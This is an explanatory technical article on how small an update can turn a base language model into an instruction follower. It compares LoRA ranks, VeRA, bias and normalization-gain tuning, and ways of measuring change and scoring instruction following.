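# How few parameters must change to turn a base model into an instruction follower

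## What has to change between a base model and an instruction follower, and how is the change counted?

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, which often doesn't help a person who wants an answer. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model answer requests, and nearly every chat assistant has gone through it.

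Turning a base model into an instruction follower takes much less work than pretraining it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that tuning the InstructGPT models used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The change to the model can also be small. Ordinary instruction tuning adjusts all of a network's billions of parameters, but researchers have found that they can train a fraction of one percent of them, freeze the rest, and still get a model that follows instructions. They disagree about what this means, partly because "small" can refer to several different quantities.

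InstructGPT is a tuned version of GPT-3, a base model. OpenAI showed the two models' responses side by side for a prompt asking them to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quoted InstructGPT's reply, which began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. Such a prompt could well come from a list of exercises, where the most likely text after one item is another item.

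The example makes the gap look wider than it is, because a base model will often answer if the prompt shows it how. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three question-and-answer pairs before the real question, since base models do not reliably follow an instruction without examples.

### What the training does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the loss is computed only on the response. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the objective as minimizing the average of −log p(response | instruction) over all the pairs. Each training step changes the weights a little to make the example response more probable after its instruction.

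In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers first wrote demonstrations for an SFT stage, then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings to predict which output a labeler would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The labelers preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For mathematics, the reward can simply be one point for a correct final answer.

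Both kinds of training change the model's weights but not its architecture. Subtracting the base weights from the tuned weights gives the weight delta, ΔW = W_tuned − W_base, which has one entry for every weight in the model and captures every change made by tuning.

The trainable parameters are the numbers that training may change while the others stay frozen. In full fine-tuning that is all of them. The most common way to have fewer is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which takes in a vector x and puts out Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

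W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model. After training, they can add the product into W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, with the division by r, learning curves for different values of r coincide at the start of training, and roughly the same learning rate suits all of them.

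The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the added matrix BA can change the output. BA is a sum of r terms, each built from one column b of B and one row a of A. Each term adds b to the output in proportion to how much of the direction a the input contains. At rank 1 there is only one term, so the change to the layer's output lies along the same line for every input, and only its size and sign vary. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

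Biases and normalization gains are two other, smaller targets. A bias is a vector b that a layer adds to its output, the same for every input, so the layer computes Wx + b. Normalization keeps a network's internal vectors at a standard size. In the common version, the network divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, then multiplies the result by a learned number. The gain is the set of these learned numbers, one per coordinate.

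### The count for one model

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The width is the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token. Each layer contains seven matrices, four in attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in a feed-forward block with an inner width of 14,336.

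A rank-1 update to a matrix has d_in + d_out parameters. For the query and output matrices of attention, that is 8,192 each. The key and value matrices have only 1,024 outputs, so their updates have 5,120 parameters each, and updates to the three feed-forward matrices have 18,432 each. The total is 81,920 per layer and 2,621,440 for all 32 layers. Thinking Machines gives 3 million for the same model, which fits a count that also includes the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the 128,256 tokens of the vocabulary. Including that matrix brings the total to 2,753,792.

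Each layer normalizes twice, and the model normalizes once more at the end, which makes 65 gain vectors. The model has no biases to tune. The configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) has them switched off in both attention and feed-forward blocks, so getting the effect of a bias requires adding new vectors.

| What training may change in Llama-3.1-8B | Count | Share of all weights | Storage at 16 bits each |
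|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | about 8.03 billion | 100% | 16 GB |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all seven matrices of every layer | 2,621,440 | 0.033% | 5.2 MB |
| All normalization gains (65 × 4,096) | 266,240 | 0.0033% | 0.53 MB |
| One added vector per layer (32 × 4,096) | 131,072 | 0.0016% | 0.26 MB |

### Four measures of a small change

The table orders the methods by trainable parameters, and the gains have a tenth as many as the smallest possible LoRA on all layers. The order reverses if the methods are compared by the rank of the change they make. Changing a gain vector by δ has the same effect as changing the matrix that multiplies the normalized vector by W·diag(δ), where W is that matrix before any gain is folded in and diag(δ) is a matrix with δ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If no entry of δ is zero, this change has the same rank as W, which can be in the thousands. So 4,096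 numbers can make a change that no low-rank LoRA could copy exactly. A low rank also doesn't guarantee few parameters. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion for rank-256 LoRA on all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices, close to a tenth of the model.

Finished models show the same split. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after RL for seven algorithms and ten models. RL had effectively changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, yet the updates to almost all matrices were nearly full-rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank, as a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal does. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SFT left only about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged, compared with 70% to 95% for RL. These shares depend on how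 small a difference must be to count as no change.

Rank is also harder to measure in a finished delta than to set in advance. Training leaves small irregular differences everywhere, so nearly any real delta has full rank in the strict sense, and researchers instead ask how many directions account for most of it. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats the delta as a low-rank signal plus a residual that behaves like random noise. A low measured rank does not necessarily come from tuning, however. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports the difference between two checkpoints of a 1B model that turned out to be unrelated. The stable rank of that difference (a version of rank that gives little weight to faint directions, scaled here to stay below one) was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for a real SFT update and 0.336 for pure noise.

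A third measure is the number of bits needed to store the change, which depends on how many numbers it contains and how precisely each must be recorded. A one-bit delta keeps a single sign per weight and a few scale factors. It alters all of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B's layers but takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, where 16-bit numbers would need 14. Task complexity is a stricter way of counting bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, here with the model's weights available to the program.

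The last measure is how far the weights moved, given by the norm of the delta (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, divides the norm of ΔW by the norm of the pretrained W, and the same formula works for language models. Full instruction tuning updates every weight, but the change is small by this measure. For seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports a cosine of 0.99 or more between the two sets of weights. If the two sets have equal norms, the norm of the delta is at most about 14% of the norm of the weights. *ZipLLM* (2025) plots the deltas of three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the entries cluster tightly around zero. Subtracting a Mistral model of nearly the same architecture from the same Llama base gives a far wider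 spread.

Norm is independent of the other measures. Multiplying a delta by one half halves its norm but doesn't change its rank or the number of changed weights. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* scales the deltas of released models by factors from 0 to 1.25 to get models partway between base and tuned, or somewhat past tuned. A rank-1 LoRA update can also have a large norm, because the LoRA formula doesn't limit the length of its two vectors.

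It is also easy to confuse the number of values that training adjusts with the number of weights that change as a result. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the size of the smallest random subspace of the weights in which training reaches a set share of full performance. *Spectral Unforgetting* recounts an early experiment in which the text encoder RoBERTa reached 90% of full performance on a paraphrase test with about 200 trainable numbers. A random projection spread each of those numbers over the whole network, so training could still change every weight.

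### How instruction following is scored

Whether a small change "works" depends on the test. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more instructions that a program can check, so scoring requires no judgment. There are 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, including a given keyword three times, or putting the whole output in JSON. The score is either the share of instructions followed or, more strictly, the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction.

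Checking by program still produces errors. If the prompt demands a certain closing sentence and the model prints it in bold, a plain text comparison counts the response as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a loose score, which also accepts a response if it passes once the bold marks, the first line or the last line are removed. But removing a line can let through a response that breaks a word limit. The same GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% when counted by prompt with strict checking and 85.4% when counted by instruction with loose checking.

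IFEval doesn't measure the quality of an answer. A false or pointless essay passes if it meets requirements such as a minimum length or no commas. A base model also scores above zero, because it can satisfy "at least 400 words" just by rambling. Some studies therefore report the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gain from full fine-tuning that a restricted method achieves. If the base model scores 30, full fine-tuning 70 and the restricted method 60, the method has recovered 75% of the gap.

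Judged benchmarks score whole answers. In AlpacaEval, a strong language model compares two models' answers to the same request, which gives a win rate where 50% means equal quality. MT-Bench uses two-turn questions, and a judge model usually grades each answer. Hewitt and colleagues used AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, to compare models with an instruction-tuned copy of the same base. The untouched base model Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time. In their experience, typical base model output scores in the low single digits and reasonable responses score above 10%, so a model with a 20% win rate can be answering sensibly even though it usually loses.

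A win rate can only be interpreted relative to the opponent, and it is affected by the judge's errors, which Zhou and colleagues consider the main weakness of the approach. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) adds that judged protocols are expensive and hard to reproduce. They also measure something different from IFEval. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on carefully selected examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the gains did not carry over to IFEval, where training on the full dataset did best. Accuracy on mathematics problems is an even less direct measure of instruction following. Several of the smallest recorded updates were tested on such problems, some of them in models that had already been instruction-tuned, and those results are more about solving problems than learning to answer.

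### Two readings of the small numbers

If a very small update can turn a base model into an instruction follower, one explanation is that a few specific directions carry instruction following and every successful tuning moves the model along them. This low-dimensional reading builds on Hu and colleagues' proposal that the change in weights during adaptation to tasks in general has a low "intrinsic rank". It adds the claim that separate tunings find the same directions. If it is right, updates from different data, random seeds and methods will overlap, a method that cannot reach those directions will fail however many parameters it has, and removing the directions from a tuned model will remove the behaviour.

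The re-expression reading is that the base model already contains the behaviour and that many different small changes can select it. OpenAI suggested a similar idea in 2022, when it described its tuning as a way to unlock abilities GPT-3 already had. According to a 2023 version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, as quoted by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches the model which formats to use with users.

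Hewitt and colleagues found evidence for this view when they trained Llama-2-7B on responses alone, with the instructions deleted. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned copy. A model trained only on poems won about 23%, but one trained on chess games won 2.1% and mostly wrote chess games. The base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. Llama-2's pretraining text may have included instruction data, so it is uncertain where the behaviour came from, but the results were similar for OLMo-7B, a base model whose makers had not intentionally included any.

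If instruction tuning re-expresses abilities the base model already has, unrelated methods should work, including a well-made prompt that changes no weights, and their updates need not resemble each other. A number of trainable parameters that is ample for eliciting an ability the model already has should also be too small for teaching it one it lacks.

The two readings can both be partly true, because one is about where the change happens and the other is about where the ability comes from. A base model might already contain the whole mapping from requests to answers, even if only a few kinds of change would make the model use it. The number of directions also depends on whether one compares weights or activations. Rank-1 updates in two different layers share no weights, but both may push the vector that passes between layers in the same direction. They would then count as two unrelated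 changes in the weights but one change in the activations.

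## How low can the rank of a LoRA update go?

The lowest rank a LoRA update can have is 1, and researchers have trained useful models at that rank since LoRA first appeared. Whether rank 1 is enough for instruction following depends on how much data the model has to learn from, and on whether one judges the model's answers or measures how well it predicts the responses in the data.

### Rank 1 on GPT-3

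Hu and colleagues compared ranks from 1 to 64 on GPT-3, using two tasks with a fixed form of output. In WikiSQL, the model turns an English question into a database query. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They added LoRA only to the attention matrices, and got these accuracies on WikiSQL:

| Matrices with a LoRA update | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
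|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Query and value | 73.4% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| All four attention matrices | 74.1% | 74.0% | 73.9% |

Full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. Results on this task fluctuate by about half a point, so rank 1 did as well as anything else when applied to both the query and value matrices. On MultiNLI, rank 1 on the same two matrices scored 91.3%, compared with 89.5% for full fine-tuning. This update has 4.7 million trainable parameters, or 0.003% of GPT-3.

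To find out why such a low rank was enough, Hu and colleagues compared the directions learned by a rank-8 and a rank-64 run. Only the strongest direction overlapped much between the two, and they suspected that the others were mostly noise picked up during training. They also measured how strongly an original query matrix acted along the four directions of a rank-4 update. Its norm was 0.32 along those directions, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The update had a norm of 6.91, so it amplified something faintly present in the base model about twentyfold, roughly as the re-expression reading would predict. These directions belong to one matrix, however, and a model with a rank-1 update in every matrix still changes along many directions at once.

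Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a language absent from pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better. WikiSQL and MultiNLI also each require only one narrow kind of output, whereas an instruction follower has to handle all kinds of requests.

### Low ranks on instruction data

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) tuned the 7B version of LLaMA, a base model, on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's models. Their method stores the frozen model at about 4 bits per weight and trains ordinary LoRA matrices on top of it. They tried ranks of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 and found that rank made no difference to final performance, provided every layer had a LoRA update. Updating only the query and value matrices, the usual practice after Hu and colleagues,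 did not match full fine-tuning.

The comparison of layers used ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. This is a crude test of whether a model has followed an instruction. Dettmers and colleagues also tested no rank below 8. They had little reason to, because shrinking the LoRA matrices would have saved almost no memory. In a 7B model, matrices amounting to 0.2% of the weights took up 26 MB during training, while the gradients flowing into them took up 567 MB.

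Storage is a better reason to shrink them. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, calculate that a rank-16 update to GPT-3's query and value matrices takes 288 MB, or 275 TB for a million users who each have their own. VeRA replaces LoRA's trained product BA with

ΔW = Λ_b B Λ_d A

Here A and B are random matrices that never change, and all the adapted layers share a single pair. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate them, so they need no storage. Training adjusts only two vectors for each adapted matrix, d and b, which are the diagonals of Λ_d and Λ_b. The vector d has r entries, each of which scales or removes one of the r random terms. The vector b has one entry per output coordinate, which scales that coordinate of the update. All entries of b start at zero, like those of LoRA's B.

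Raising VeRA's rank by one adds a single trainable number per matrix, whereas LoRA would add a row and a column of them. VeRA can therefore have a high rank with very few parameters. For the 7B Llama model, it trains 1.6 million parameters, which is consistent with a rank of about 1,000.

Kopiczko and colleagues tuned four Llama models with one pass through a cleaned version of Alpaca. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions out of 10.

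| Model | LoRA, rank 64: parameters | LoRA score | VeRA: parameters | VeRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 159.9 million | 5.03 | 1.6 million | 4.77 |
| Llama 13B | 250.3 million | 5.31 | 2.4 million | 5.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 159.9 million | 5.19 | 1.6 million | 5.08 |
| Llama 2 13B | 250.3 million | 5.77 | 2.4 million | 5.93 |

The untuned Llama 13B scored 2.61, so VeRA achieved 97% of LoRA's gain on that model with a hundredth of the parameters. The comparison doesn't include a fully fine-tuned model, and with so few questions and a single judge, the smaller differences could easily be noise. Still, the result was early evidence from base models that chat quality hardly depends on a hundred million trainable parameters. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA later froze even more of the update.

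### Where low ranks leave the learning curve

In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines measured log loss instead of scoring answers. Log loss is the quantity that SFT minimizes, and it shows small differences that a judge would miss.

Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. One was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. For instruction following, Thinking Machines trained for one epoch on Tulu 3, an open collection of instruction data. For reasoning, it used part of the OpenThoughts3 dataset.

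It also repeated every run at a range of learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) and plotted, for each rank, the lowest loss any rate had reached by each step. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would put one of them at a disadvantage. Among LoRA runs, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and was somewhat lower at rank 1.

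With full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank runs followed the same line at first, then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier they slowed. Their loss kept falling, but each further improvement took more training than with full fine-tuning.

LoRA updates of different ranks start out the same, on average, because the LoRA formula divides by the rank, r. This makes the added matrix a constant times the average of r terms. The terms are all initialized in the same way, so each has the same expected change in the first training step. Their average has that expected change too, whether r is 1 or 512.

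Later, the training examples start to conflict, with some benefiting from a push in one direction and others from a different push. Full fine-tuning can accommodate both, but a rank-1 update can only change the output along a single line, so the result is a compromise. Thinking Machines describes this as the update running out of capacity.

On instruction data, then, rank 1 matches full fine-tuning only early in training. The post didn't score any answers in its SFT experiments, so it doesn't show whether the rank-1 models gave worse ones. It also doesn't make clear whether the Tulu 3 runs started from base models. It names a base checkpoint, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, in its comparison of layers, but gives only the model families for its comparison of ranks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results that lists instruction-tuned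 checkpoints, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for the SFT runs. If that list is right, those runs show how fast a model that already followed instructions learned from new examples, rather than how a base model learns to answer.

### Which matrices need an update

Thinking Machines agreed with Dettmers and colleagues that LoRA on attention alone does worse, and it ruled out a smaller parameter count as the reason. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 had a higher loss than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, even though the two have similar parameter counts (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Thinking Machines found no further benefit from adding attention updates to feed-forward updates, whereas Dettmers and colleagues had found some.

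A possible reason is the way training on one example affects the model's predictions for others. Early in fine-tuning, a step on one example changes the prediction for a second example roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. This dot product is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the matrices with the most weights contribute most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each layer. Applying LoRA to every matrix approximately preserves the whole sum, so early training resembles full fine-tuning. Applying it only to attention leaves out the feed-forward matrices' contribution, which is the largest, and a higher rank can't restore it.

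On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, averaging each training step over a larger batch of examples also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, though.

### Counting the bits in the training signal

Thinking Machines found that RL with a rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. It trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, with a reward for correct answers. It avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what RL added.

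A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder set of problems. Training progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, as did scores on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, which were not in the training data. With both methods, the models began to check their own work and backtrack.

Thinking Machines' explanation is that RL provides very little information. It used a policy gradient method, in which the model writes a response and the update is the gradient of that response's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward for the same problem. The gradient depends only on the model and its response, so any information in the update about which answers are correct must come from the advantage, which is a single number. The information gained from a response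 therefore can't exceed the entropy of that number, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

For a reward that is either one or zero, that means at most about one bit per response. If the model gets a problem right 10% of the time, each response supplies 0.47 bits, and if it never gets the problem right, it learns nothing. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. Earlier work on synthetic data, which Thinking Machines cites, found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the update could store almost 20 times that maximum.

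The same reasoning led Thinking Machines to predict that low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose RL training involved 5.3 million responses. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the practitioner kalomaze also considers the density of the learning signal the main limit on LoRA.

SFT supplies far more information than RL because every token of an example response carries some. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss at around 1 bit per token, so a thousand-token response carries about a thousand bits, compared with one bit for a response of the same length in RL. The total loss over the first epoch is the number of bits needed to encode the whole dataset using the model, which is an upper limit on what the model would have to store to memorize it.

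These figures give a very rough estimate of where rank 1 should begin to run out of capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, 3 million parameters hold 6 million bits, enough for about 6 million tokens of responses, or roughly 9,000 examples at 660 tokens each. The true requirement should be lower, because a model doesn't need to memorize its training data to generalize from it. But the 2-bit figure applies to very long training, and a single epoch may store far less in each parameter.

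Counting bits also can't prove that a rank-1 update can express a good solution, since an update could have plenty of parameters and still have too low a rank. The evidence comes from the RL experiments, where rank 1 was enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues let RL change every weight, the updates were nearly full-rank, but high rank in an unrestricted update doesn't prove that the task requires it.

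These RL results come from math problems, where a correct final answer earns the full reward. This training may well make a base model better at answering questions, but Thinking Machines didn't test the models on general instructions.

### Replications

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 comparison on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, with 500 steps of RL on mathematics problems. The average reward during training followed the same curve with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. This is a fairly weak test, since Hugging Face's guide includes no scores on problems outside the training set. Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for SFT on datasets of the usual size and ranks between 1 and 32 for RL.

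mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* covers both SFT and RL on Qwen3-4B, with the first 6,400 examples of the SFT dataset. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning, and again its best learning rate was about ten times higher. In SFT, lower ranks did best with lower rates. With so few examples, the SFT result supports the claim that LoRA keeps up when data is scarce, but says little about when low ranks fall behind.

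The models named in both replications, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, have already had instruction tuning, and their makers publish the base versions under separate names. The replications therefore support the claim that small updates can be enough for further training, but they don't show that a rank 1 update can turn a base model into an instruction follower.

### The gap on code and mathematics

A year before *LoRA Without Regret*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA at its usual ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applying LoRA to all the matrices in every layer.

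Some of their runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In these runs, no LoRA rank matched full fine-tuning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems checked with unit tests, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% after 20 billion tokens of code. The rank-256 model solved 22.4%, about the same as full fine-tuning after 4 billion tokens. On GSM8K, after training on mathematical pages, the best scores were 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for rank 256.

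The capacity argument explains this. Each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million parameters in Llama-2-7B, so a rank-256 update has about 640 million parameters and could store 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain roughly 20 billion bits. Thinking Machines cites this work for the same conclusion, that LoRA falls short on datasets as large as those used for pretraining.

Other runs used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. On mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4% on GSM8K and rank 256 reached 63.4%, compared with 64.2% for full fine-tuning. Rank made a large difference on programming. After four epochs, rank 16 solved 35.8% of HumanEval problems, rank 64 solved 41.7% and rank 256 solved 49.8%. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%.

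Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks do better on mathematics than on code because English word problems are closer to the pretraining text. They also found that full fine-tuning changed the weights by matrices with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. They thought this might explain part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the rank-1 RL results weaken that explanation.

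In both works, a high enough rank matches full fine-tuning on instruction data, and lower ranks fall behind once there is enough to learn, so the two agree more than their titles suggest. But the programming result is hard to explain by capacity alone. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 update could store about 80 million bits, slightly more than the roughly 73 million in the programming data. A rank-64 update could store more than four times as much as the data contained, yet it still scored 8 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning.

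Step size may be part of the reason. Biderman and colleagues set α to 2r, so LoRA's multiplier α/r was 2 at every rank. The added matrix was therefore twice the sum of its r terms, while Thinking Machines used a multiple of their average. With the sum, a rank-256 update would initially move about 16 times as far as a rank-16 update at the same learning rate. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, but if all three ranks shared one rate, the low ranks would have learned more slowly for a reason unrelated to capacity. Thinking Machines says it can't yet accurately predict where LoRA will stop matching full fine-tuning.

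Low-rank updates also preserved more of the base model's general ability, which Biderman and colleagues measured as the average score on three tests of common sense and science. After training on the programming questions, the rank-64 model scored 0.509 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.414. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same advantage when both methods fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less merely because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also measured a substantial loss of earlier abilities with plain LoRA, and recovered about 4 percentage points by penalizing changes to the weights most important to those abilities.

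### How equal scores can hide unequal loss

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the result most relevant to instruction following is that even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench after training on Tulu-v2-mix, a general mixture of chat and other tasks. Thinking Machines found that low ranks fell behind on Tulu 3, a later collection from the same series. The two studies used different datasets, models and measures, so both findings could be correct.

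Hu and colleagues had already seen such a split when they trained GPT-2 Medium to write short descriptions from structured data. They measured the loss on held-out examples and BLEU, which scores a text by the word sequences it shares with reference texts.

| Rank | Loss (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 68.72 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 70.38 |
| 16 | 1.16 | 69.61 |
| 128 | 1.16 | 68.73 |

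Ranks 1 and 128 tied on BLEU, although rank 128 had a clearly lower loss. Rank 4 had the best BLEU score but not the lowest loss, possibly because Hu and colleagues tuned some of the training settings at that rank.

Such splits happen because loss depends on the probability the model gives to every token in a reference response, whereas a judge's score depends only on the text the model writes. Suppose one model gives the right next word a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%. The loss on that word is 0.74 bits for the first model and 0.15 bits for the second. If each model always writes its most probable word, both write that word and a judge sees no difference.

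A model also lowers its loss by predicting the particular wording, facts and habits of the people or models that wrote the training responses. Learning these details takes a great deal of capacity, but it may add little to a grade out of 10 on 80 questions, because a model can answer a question just as well in different words.

A low-rank update can also have a worse loss than full fine-tuning and nearly the same chat quality. In a long response, only a few tokens may determine whether the model answers the request or continues it with another request of the same kind. These tokens hardly affect a loss averaged over hundreds of tokens, but they strongly affect chat quality. If a low-rank update learns those choices early in training, while it still keeps pace with full fine-tuning, falling behind later would raise its loss but barely change its chat quality. That would reconcile the MT-Bench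 results with the learning curves, but it is a conjecture, because Thinking Machines did not break its losses down by type of token.

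## Is it enough to tune only biases or normalization gains?

Biases and normalization gains have fewer parameters than even a rank-1 LoRA update, and they can change a model in fewer ways. In the most direct test on general instruction data, a model learned a good deal when only its biases were trained, but it ended well behind full fine-tuning. Training only the gains, or only one added vector per layer, has sometimes matched full fine-tuning, but those results came from image tasks and mathematics.

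### What a shift and a stretch can do

Suppose a layer represents each token by two numbers. A bias of (3, 0) adds 3 to the first number of every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same. A gain of (4, 1) multiplies the first number by 4 and leaves the second alone, so it moves tokens with a large first number further. A LoRA update can add some of the second number to the first, which neither a bias nor a gain can do.

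The next layer can still turn either change into different behaviour for different tokens. Say it has a unit that subtracts the second number from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative:

| Token | Output before tuning | With bias (3, 0) | With gain (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 20) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The same bias raises the output by 3 for one token, by 1 for another and not at all for the last. Before tuning, the unit is active when the first number exceeds the second. With the bias, it is active when the first number plus 3 exceeds the second. With the gain, it is active when four times the first number exceeds the second. On a graph of the two numbers, the bias shifts the boundary between active and inactive, while the gain tilts it.

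Real models have thousands of coordinates and smoother functions, and the effects compound over dozens of layers. But all the mixing of coordinates comes from matrices that pretraining has already fixed. Tuning can only change what goes into them and how strongly, which makes these methods a fairly clean test of the re-expression reading. (Researchers have also trained normalization alone in networks with random weights, which bears more on teaching than on elicitation.)

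In models like Llama-3.1-8B, gains are also limited by their placement. One gain vector scales the shared input to the query, key and value matrices, so training can't rescale a coordinate for the queries without also rescaling it for the keys and values. No gain comes directly before the attention output matrix or the last feed-forward matrix. Some methods add scaling vectors elsewhere. Hugging Face's *IA3* describes a method that scales the keys, the values and the activations inside the feed-forward block.

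### BitFit and LN-tuning

Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg introduced bias-only tuning in 2021 under the name BitFit. They worked with masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. BitFit freezes every weight matrix and trains the bias vectors, usually with a separate set for each task.

Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained the normalization layers instead. BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean μ of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, then applies a gain g and a bias b:

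LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. LN-tuning trains g and b, so it combines a stretch with a shift.

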